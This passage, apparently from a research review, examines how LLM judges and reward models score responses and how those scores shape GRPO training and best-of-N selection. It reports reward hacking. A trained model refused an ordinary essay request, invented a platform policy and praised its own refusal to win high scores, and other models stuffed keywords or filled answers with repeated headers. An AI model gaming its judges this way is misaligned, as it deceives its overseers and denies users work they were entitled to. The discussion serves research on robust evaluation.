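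The researchers then asked for a score out of 100 and averaged all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. Conflicts fell to 14.9% for Llama and 22.6% for GPT-4o. Rounding therefore seems to explain about a third of Llama's conflicts and a fifth of GPT-4o's. The true shares may be lower, because averaged scores are almost never exactly equal and some former ties will match the choice by luck.

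In most of the transitivity violations in the same study, a judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but picked a winner between A and C. A single scale can easily produce this pattern. If three answers deserve 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, and the judge treats any difference below half a point as a tie, it will tie each neighbouring pair but prefer the third answer to the first. The psychologist Duncan Luce made the same point in 1956 with cups of coffee that each contain slightly more sugar than the one before.

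A finer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra values. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores cluster near the top of the scale, with two judges averaging between 7 and 8 even for responses that had lost a comparison. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values.

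Across 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 rated the two answers equal 59.8% of the time when it scored each one separately and 3.9% of the time when it compared them directly. With ties broken at random, the scores agreed with the reference labels on 60.5% of pairs and the direct choices on 80.6%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the labels differed, the direct choices were 78.5% accurate. The judge could evidently detect differences that its scores did not show. The labels are only a proxy for quality, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the overall task easier.

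Paired comparisons did not always help. When the judge had to select the best of four answers, a full set of comparisons did worse than single scores once Landesberg accounted for the tokens used, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Single scores can also be much more informative than GPT-5's were. In a sample of 500 questions, GPT-5.2's scores captured 69.4% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick, compared with 21.0% for GPT-5 in the main test.

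### Answers that differ only in tone

Researchers often prefer paired comparisons to single scores, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier work in which comparisons were more stable and closer to human judgments. However, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that changes in style swayed judges much more often when they compared answers than when they scored them separately. The study took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of varied conversations, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, under instructions not to change the facts. On average, the rewrite reversed the preference in about 35% of cases when judges compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7.

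The three rewrites were very different, but their average flip rates were nearly identical, at 34.9% to 35.5% for choices and 9.0% to 9.7% for scores. Much of the effect may therefore come from having a capable model rewrite the answer, whatever the style. The study had no neutral rewrite as a control. An expert-sounding version of an open-ended answer may also be a better answer, in which case the new preference is not a mistake.

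The gap between 35% and 9% also doesn't prove that tone affects choices more than scores, because rounding can hide the same effect in the scores. Suppose a judge rates two answers 6.2 and 5.9 before rounding, and an assertive tone adds 0.4 to the weaker one. The weaker answer now wins a paired comparison, 6.3 to 6.2. But if the judge gives whole-number scores, both answers get a 6 with or without the assertive tone.

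A more controlled experiment by Tripathi and colleagues gives better evidence. They wrote answers to prompts that set three formatting rules, checked compliance with a program, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When an answer that broke one or two rules was made more assertive, two large judges became much less likely to choose the compliant answer. The same judges' accuracy with single scores stayed about the same. Rounding can't easily explain this, because a tone strong enough to reverse many choices should also have raised some of the scores. Tone seems to affect these judges more when they compare answers than when they score them singly.

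### Close pairs and planted errors

*The Coin Flip Judge?* compared single scores with paired comparisons on 29 tasks, each with two strong answers. Over 50 runs, the average gap between the two answers' mean scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The judges still picked winners in the paired comparisons, and the 14% flip rate mentioned earlier is the share of these choices that went against a judge's own majority. The paper calls this a paradox and concludes that paired comparison makes judges pick a winner even when the difference between the answers is weak or absent.

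The choices were more stable than the scores would suggest. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If a judge drew one such score for each answer and picked the higher, average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 would make it agree with its majority choice only about 59% and 66% of the time. The actual rate was 86%, though the estimates are rough because noise varied between tasks. Direct comparison may have detected small differences that the scores could not capture, because the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room to separate them. It may equally have added a bias, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations without correct labels.

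The instability was also concentrated in some tasks. Fourteen of the 29 tasks had an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the other fifteen averaged 23.6%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs dominate measures of inconsistency but often matter least for recovering a ranking. Similarly, an unstable verdict does little harm when a team is choosing between two nearly equal answers.

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 long conversations, each followed by one response that uses the user's history properly and one with a planted error, so every pair has a correct winner. In one case, a mother has repeatedly said that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy, and the faulty response recommends a gym's nutrition station without mentioning the allergy. The two responses are meant to match in style, completeness and factual correctness.

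Five judges scored each response in a pair from 1 to 5 and, separately, chose between the two responses. The scores ranked the right response higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, so they ranked the wrong one higher in about 1%. The choices were right in 89.0% of pairs. Random tie-breaking would bring the scores to 81%, so the advantage of comparison is closer to 8 points than to the raw 26. The choices must have been right on at least 69% of the tied pairs, even if they were right on every pair that the scores separated.

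An omission is easier to notice when two responses appear side by side. The response about the nutrition station reads well alone, but next to one that warns about nuts, the lack of a warning is clear. Liu and colleagues point out that a judge's success with this contrast does not mean it can assess a response on its own.

### Why the results do not simply conflict

| Study | Pairs | Correct verdict | Single scores | Choices |
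|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | equally compliant, different tone | tie | 85–93% tied | 2–7% tied |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | two strong answers | unknown | average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 | 14% against the majority |
| Liu and colleagues | one planted error, similar style | the sound response | 63.0% right, 35.9% tied | 89.0% right |

A tie is correct for the equally compliant pairs in the first row, but it misses a real difference in the planted-error pairs in the last row. The same judge could do well on both if it gave single scores on a coarse scale for the first and chose directly between responses for the second. The results depend on how small a difference the judge can express, how readily it declares a tie, and how much weight it gives to tone. The planted-error pairs match in style, so they provide little evidence about the weight of tone, and little can be learned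 about fine distinctions in quality from the equally compliant pairs, which don't differ in quality.

Averaging repeated scores gives finer distinctions, and counting a preference only when the same answer wins in both presentation orders produces more ties. A team can make both changes without changing what the judge measures. For example, neither removes a preference for assertive answers that persists across runs and orders.

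### Does a comparison measure something else?

Some evidence suggests that comparing answers can change the construct being measured. Besides the experiment with formatting rules, Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one. The relative order of the two unchanged answers reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, although a third answer should make no difference if the models rate every answer on a single scale. They did not report how often the order reversed when the same ranking was rerun, so some of these reversals are probably noise. Reversals were more common when the replaced answer came first, which suggests a position effect.

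However, when single scores tied, judges comparing the two responses directly still tended to pick the better one, in both Landesberg's data and PersEvalBench. If comparison had made the judges assess something unrelated, they would have been right on only about half of those pairs. Most plausibly, both formats mostly reflect the same quality, but comparison picks up smaller differences and, when the responses differ in style, gives more weight to style.

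That conclusion is provisional because none of these studies reports the regression described above, which predicts each choice from the scores and a style difference together. Tripathi and colleagues also used older open models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The same test on current judges might give a smaller or larger effect.

A scale built from comparisons is not necessarily closer to the intended construct than direct scores are. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) examined pairs of texts that an LLM's direct scores ranked in one order and a Bradley–Terry scale built from human comparisons ranked in the other. Four new annotators judged these pairs blind and usually agreed with the LLM's scores. The two rankings differed in both judge (LLM or human) and format (direct scores or comparisons), so the result doesn't isolate the effect of format.

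### Changing the form of the input

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, kept the task the same and changed the text the reward model reads. They applied 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench, the English benchmark mentioned in the previous section. Some used fixed templates, such as ten quotation marks around each text. Others imitated everyday noise, such as typos or speech recognition errors, and the rest targeted code, mathematics or safety. The researchers tested seven classifier reward models and three generative ones, which saw both responses and picked one.

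The test required the better response to stay ahead after both responses were changed, but it allowed their scores to move, because quotation marks might reasonably lower a response's score for style. This is a sensible criterion, but it cannot detect a change in strictness or scale that leaves the order intact. Some transformations changed the scores drastically but hardly affected accuracy.

All ten models lost accuracy, in some cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. They included small and large models, and both classifiers and generative models. The classifier that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

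The drop in accuracy is easiest to explain for the mathematics pairs. In the original benchmark, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always has it under a heading. A model can therefore pick the correct solution by the box alone, and the original score doesn't show how much it relied on layout rather than correctness. When the researchers swapped the two layouts, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so at least 22% of the verdicts depended on layout. A model that relied only on layout would have fallen to 0%, so correctness still had a large influence on the verdicts.

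More recent prompted judges may be steadier under small changes. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 rarely reacted to harmless edits, but those edits were milder than many in reWordBench, and the cut-offs made judges more likely to be classed as steady.

### Which transformations preserve the construct

A lower accuracy after a transformation counts against the reward model only if the better response is still better. This is clearer for some transformations than for others:

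| Transformation | Is the better response still better? |
|---|---|
| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | yes, for a human reader |
| Quotation marks around both responses | yes, since both lose equally in style |
| Random deletion of characters | usually, but "30 days" could become "3 days" |
| Deletion of one word | usually, but not if the word is "not" |
| "Bad" after every line of the correct code, "good" after every line of the faulty code | for correctness yes, for overall quality arguably not |
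| A request to ignore safety rules, added to a harmful prompt | yes, if the policy requires refusal regardless |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits imitating everyday noise may not preserve meaning perfectly. For word deletion and two other edits, they kept only texts whose numerical representation stayed close to the original's. This filter removes badly garbled texts but may miss the deletion of a "not", which changes a sentence's meaning but little else.

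Comments don't affect how a program runs, but a judge of overall code quality could fairly mark down a program with the comment "bad" on every line. The researchers also tested a version that avoids this problem by putting "bad" on both programs.

### Training a reward model to ignore paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a classifier reward model steadier. For each response y with human score s, a language model wrote a paraphrase ỹ. Training then minimised the average of

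$$\big(RM(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where x is the user's prompt and RM is the model's score. The first part rewards agreement with the human score, which keeps the model sensitive to quality, and the second penalises any difference between the response and its paraphrase. The researchers set α to 10. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original pairs, then on the transformed ones.

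| Category | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, which contains subtler conversations, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, while accuracy on the transformed pairs rose by 3.6 points. Wu and colleagues argue that quirks of the benchmark inflated the original accuracy, so losing some of it may do no harm. That argument doesn't hold for safety, where accuracy also fell on the transformed pairs.

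On Chat Hard, the drop caused by paraphrases surprisingly hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop from all other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The penalty seems to have made the model rely less on surface features in general. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same human scores helped less, leaving a drop of 12.9 points.

The penalised model was steadier and also selected better outputs. In the main test, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, and a Llama 3 judge preferred the penalised model's picks to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. The result held when the researchers controlled for length. The same Llama model had written the training paraphrases, so the judge may share some preferences with the reward model it favoured.

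In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that a paraphrase can accidentally change qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy, and so teach a model to ignore them. Their method trains for both sensitivity and invariance. To teach sensitivity, they use a language model to improve or damage one quality of an answer, and train the reward model to prefer the better version. To teach invariance without rewriting anything, they pair two existing answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Since neither answer is relevant, neither should score higher for being longer or more polished.

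In one set of results, a 9-billion-parameter model with standard training averaged 80.6% accuracy on RewardBench and 60.0% on a reconstruction of reWordBench. With the new method, it averaged 85.2% and 67.9%. The drop between benchmarks shrank only from about 21 to 17 points, so most of the gain on transformed inputs came from a more accurate model overall. Srivastava and colleagues also compared ways of teaching invariance, and a different method beat paraphrases on each benchmark. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while rewriting the worse answer until its content matched the better one, then labeling the two a tie, worked best on the transformed inputs.

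## What differences between framings do when the score is a training reward

Whether a difference between framings matters depends on how the training algorithm uses the scores. For example, a judge that scores every answer one point too low can make benchmark results wrong but still provide good rewards for training.

### What group normalisation cancels

Many developers train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the model in training writes a group of responses, and the judge scores them. GRPO turns each score r into an *advantage*:

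$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose one framing scores the whole group, with intercept a and loading b, and let u be the framing's own effect on each response, such as a bonus for politeness. Then r = a + bq + u, and

$$A_i=\frac{b\,(q_i-\bar q)+(u_i-\bar u)}{\mathrm{sd}(bq+u)}$$

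The intercept cancels, and if u is zero, any positive b does too, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out this invariance to shift and scale. They also show that with only two responses per group, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so a gap of half a point has the same effect on training as a gap of five points.

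Here are the advantages for the four invented framings from the discussion of measurement invariance. B is stricter than A, C has half A's loading, and D mixes accuracy with politeness.

| Answer | A, B and C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, curt | 1.34 | −1.30 |
| One small slip | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Several errors | −0.45 | −0.56 |
| "60 days", very friendly | −1.34 | 1.30 |

A team could switch between framings A, B and C from one prompt to the next without changing the training signal, but under D the model learns to give the friendly wrong answer.

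This result depends on two conditions. The scores must not cluster at the end of the scale, because tied answers get equal advantages however much they differ in quality. Noise must also be small compared with the effect of quality. The formula depends only on the ratio u/b, so a framing's peculiarities and rerun noise both have more influence when its loading is low. If four equally good responses score 7, 7, 7 and 7.1 by chance, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73. *Part I* (2025), a study of training choices for reasoning models, found that dividing by a very small standard deviation amplifies updates in this way and can make training less stable.

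The cancellation also fails when a group mixes framings. Suppose a team picks a template at random for each response, and the correct answer gets B while the answer with one small slip gets A. Both score 7, so the correct answer no longer scores higher. If the correct answer gets C instead, it scores 6.5, below the answer with the slip. The same thing can happen if the judge's instruction is written in the language of each response and the model answers one prompt in several languages.

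Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced one called Dr. GRPO, and a method called RLOO is the same up to a constant factor, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows. The intercept still cancels under these methods but the loading does not, so framing C would produce updates half as large as A's. How much this matters depends on the rest of the training objective. A common one penalises the model, with strength β, for moving away from its starting point π₀. The best policy is then

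$$\pi(x\mid p)\ \propto\ \pi_0(x\mid p)\,\exp\!\big(r(p,x)/\beta\big)$$

and halving the loading has the same effect as doubling β. If different prompts use different framings, those with the larger loadings also pull harder on the model.

### Where strictness and scale return

| Use of the score | Does strictness matter? | Does scale matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection, one framing | no | no |
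| GRPO, one framing per group | no | no |
| GRPO without the division | no | yes, for the size of updates |
| GRPO on a sum of several rewards | no | yes, for the weight of each reward |
| GRPO on a group that mixes framings | yes | yes |
| Pass mark or data filter | yes | yes |

A change of construct matters in every row.

A pass mark makes strictness matter even in GRPO. Suppose four answers score 8, 7, 7 and 6 under A, and the reward is 1 for a score of at least 6 and 0 otherwise. All four pass, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Under B, the last answer fails and the prompt produces an update. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) shows that some prompts produce updates more often than others. In its runs, with groups of eight and rewards for correct answers, the average easy prompt contributed to 5.26 training steps and the average prompt in a harder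 set to 2.14.

Strictness also changes how much weight a prompt gets when it contributes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that, in the limit of large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement on a prompt by 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the probability that the model passes the prompt. A stricter framing that lowers the pass rate from 50% to 10% raises this weight from 2 to 3.3.

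Filters also depend on the level of the scores. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses judges to flag *reward hacking*, where a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. The researchers had to set the flagging threshold separately for each judge and each training environment, because the judges used different parts of the 0-to-10 scale.

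A team may score accuracy and friendliness in separate calls to limit halo effects, then add the two scores to get one reward. Suppose the correct answer leads an incorrect one by 3 points on accuracy and trails it by 2 on friendliness, so it wins by 1. If a new framing halves the loading of the accuracy score and leaves the friendliness scores unchanged, the accuracy lead shrinks to 1.5 and the correct answer loses by half a point. Normalising the total afterwards doesn't help, because the order has already changed.

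In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the final advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the first has little influence on what the model learns.

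They demonstrated the effect by training a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one automatic metric for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more, and GRPO raised them from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One of the trained model's outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. Normalising each reward separately before adding them avoided this. A GPT-4o-mini judge then preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% under ordinary GRPO.

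Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward separately, so the scale of each framing doesn't affect the sum. But a criterion on which the responses hardly differ then counts as much as the others, even if most of its variation is noise. They recommend counting a secondary reward only when the main one reaches a threshold, which makes how strictly a framing scores matter again.

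### Selecting the best of 64

Best-of-N selection shows how much of a framing's own effect gets into the chosen responses. Suppose that, among responses to one prompt, quality accounts for 80% of the variance in scores and a framing-specific preference, say for friendliness, accounts for 20%. Let Q and U be the two parts, each with a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and assume that they are independent and normally distributed. The standardised score is

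$$s=\sqrt{0.8}\,Q+\sqrt{0.2}\,U$$

The highest of 64 such scores is on average about 2.34 SD above the mean. Given a score of s, the expected quality is √0.8·s and the expected friendliness is √0.2·s. The selected response is therefore 0.894 × 2.34 = 2.09 SD better than average, and 0.447 × 2.34 = 1.05 SD friendlier. Selecting with a perfect judge would have gained 2.34 SD of quality, so the loss is small, at 0.25 SD, but the selected responses are noticeably friendlier even though friendliness was not requested.

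In this model, quality always rises with more samples. With 1,000 samples instead of 64, the gains are 2.90 and 1.45 SD. Learned optimisation can do much worse because the model's assumptions don't hold for it. Quality often has a ceiling, since an answer can't be more than completely accurate, while friendliness or boasting can keep increasing. Some framing-specific effects are also rare and very large. If one response in 10,000 contains a trick that earns top marks, a sample of 64 will include it less than 1% of the time. A training run that generates a million responses will produce it about 100 times at that initial rate, and each occurrence makes the trick more common.

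Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, replace normality with a weaker condition, that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. If v is the variance of the error, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

on average for K samples, apart from any offset shared by the whole prompt. With v = 0.2 and K = 64, this limit is 1.29 SD of the score, against 0.47 in the example. The limit grows slowly, by only 41% when K rises from 64 to 4,096. They extend it to searches that learn from earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved given everything the search has already tried. A model that has found a trick no longer meets that condition.

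### Good correlations and poor selections

The 80% in the example refers to responses to one prompt. Researchers usually report a correlation across a whole dataset, which can be much higher. In Landesberg's test of best-of-four selection, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. GPT-5's scores matched the labels on which prompts tended to get good answers, but that doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

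The normal model makes a prediction that Landesberg's figures can test. If the score correlates with quality at r within a prompt, selection should capture a share r of the gain that a perfect judge would bring, as 2.09 is 89% of 2.34 in the example. These are the results for five judges on about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, whole dataset | Correlation, within prompts | Share of possible gain |
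|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns differ by at most six points. At the 21.0% mentioned earlier, GPT-5 did somewhat worse than predicted, and its top score was tied on 99% of prompts.

Scores under two framings can correlate highly across a dataset because both framings give low scores to answers on difficult prompts, even if they disagree about which answer to each prompt is best. If the scores will be used for selection or GRPO, a team should subtract each prompt's average score under each framing before correlating them. Very bad answers in the test set also inflate the correlation. Adding one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82.

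### What a model learned from reasoning judges

Landesberg tested only selection with fixed judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models against judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard" and used its scores from 0 to 9 to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while others gave only a score. The researchers then trained three small language models with GRPO on the judges' scores, and gpt-oss-120b graded these models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

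A judge's agreement with the gold standard did not predict how training turned out. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached a Krippendorff's α of 0.88, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning reached 0.86. Yet every model trained on judges without reasoning ended up with nearly perfect scores from its own judge and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges only delayed this. Detailed rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the agreement of a judge without reasoning to 0.90 but did not prevent the decline.

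Models trained on the reasoning judges scored highly with both. The researchers read roughly 100 outputs from one of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it had learned to deceive. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a platform policy. It then announced the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy forbidding exactly what the user had requested. All the outputs they read followed this pattern.

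The trick also worked under other framings. The researchers changed the format, content and structure of the judge's prompt and added rules against this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers instead of scoring one, the trained model won about 90% of its comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a test of invariance, the scores for these refusals would have looked stable across wording, format and judge, even though the refusals had tricked the judges.

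The experiment doesn't show that reasoning judges train better models, since the trick also worked on the gold standard. The reasoning judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and may have picked up that model's weaknesses. Judges trained to reason without those examples led to the ordinary decline instead, which fits this explanation.

Other exploits depend on one judge prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's scores. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the program made the agent open every rationale with boilerplate full of them. This trick would probably have earned much less reward under a second template that did not favour the same words.

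### Recalibration and item-response weighting

Several remedies exist, and each corrects a different part of the score. Recalibration on a fixed set of *anchor responses* corrects differences in strictness and scale, so it helps with pass marks, filters and sums of rewards. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) sampled responses from the model before reinforcement learning and used them to put every reward on a fixed common scale. The conversion may become less accurate as the model's responses become less like the anchors.

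GRPO on a single reward gains nothing from a linear correction, because its advantages don't depend on the intercept or scale of the scores. Best-of-N selection gains almost nothing even from a nonlinear correction if it preserves the order of the scores. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges this way, their overall correlation with the labels rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain they captured fell by 0.3 points. Small anchor sets are also risky. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge prompt tuned on 15 code directories exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

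Item-response weighting changes how much each criterion of a rubric counts. An ordinary rubric reward adds up the points for the criteria a response satisfies. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead estimate the quality z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts. The probability of passing criterion j is

$$P_j=\Phi\big(a_j\,(z-b_j)\big)$$

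where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning during training. Two responses that pass the same number of criteria can therefore earn different rewards.

Averaged over four datasets, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on ordinary points. Each method had only one training run. The discriminations themselves seem to add little. Letting discrimination vary raised the area under the ROC curve for predicting held-out verdicts only from 79.4% to 79.5%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%.

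This method can reduce the influence of criteria that hardly separate good responses from bad ones. But like the item response models discussed earlier, it assumes that all the criteria measure a single quality, so if most of them reward polish, the accuracy criteria may look uninformative. We can't detect this from the share of criteria satisfied, because that share depends on the same rubric.

### Dropping criteria at random

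Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on fixed medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model on a separate benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness doesn't explain this divergence, because it would have kept the two curves parallel. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By the end, many responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

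Their remedy removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", then earns a reward only some of the time. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria because scores on different sub-rubrics aren't comparable, which is also why mixing framings is harmful. Because the subset is shared, dividing by its total points doesn't change the advantages.

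Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Peak scores hardly changed, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. On science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

Most conditions had only one training run, but the 4-billion-parameter model had two on medicine with half the criteria dropped. Those two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, and the run without dropout averaged 23.2%, so the medical gains are within the ordinary variation between runs. The 7-point gain on science is harder to attribute to that variation.

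Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, and this scored higher in all six comparisons they report. But one of those comparisons used the later of two pairs of runs, and ordinary dropout did better in the earlier pair.

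Dropout works against shortcuts tied to particular criteria, but if the judge accepts an invented policy as a good reason to refuse, the response may still pass whichever criteria remain.

### Averaging over templates

A team can also score each response under several templates and average the results. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do this for steps in mathematical solutions, in order to reduce variance specific to the prompt. Their reward comes from the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, not from a rubric, but the arithmetic is the same. For n templates whose specific errors are independent,

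$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error})=\mathrm{Var}(\text{shared})+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{specific})}{n}$$

Each template's peculiarities partly cancel because they push different responses up. An error that all the templates share pushes the same responses up every time, so the average contains all of it. Suppose that only half of the 20% in the selection example is specific to the framing, and that the other half is a bias common to all framings. The best of 64 responses then has these average gains, in SD:

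| Templates averaged | Quality | Shared bias | Specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| very many | 2.21 | 0.78 | 0 |

Averaging improves the selection, but it also slightly increases the shared bias of the selected response, because fewer other errors now compete with it.

Experiments with several judge models found the same limit, although different models should share fewer errors than different prompts for one model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models made some of the same mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but with long training the reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. Wu and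 colleagues trained a reward model to score paraphrased responses alike, but this can't remove an error that affects every paraphrase equally.

Disagreement between templates doesn't reveal a shared error either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any quantity h to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every template's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Templates that all reward friendliness therefore give the same scores as accurate templates would if friendly answers were more accurate.

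Separating the two takes evidence from outside the judge, and an exploit audit like Roy and colleagues' can supply some of it. A single outside check can't measure the shared error, because the check's mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the templates. Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks whose mistakes are unrelated. For the headphones question, a program could compare the number of days in each answer with the shop's policy, and a person who hasn't seen the program's results could read the same answers.
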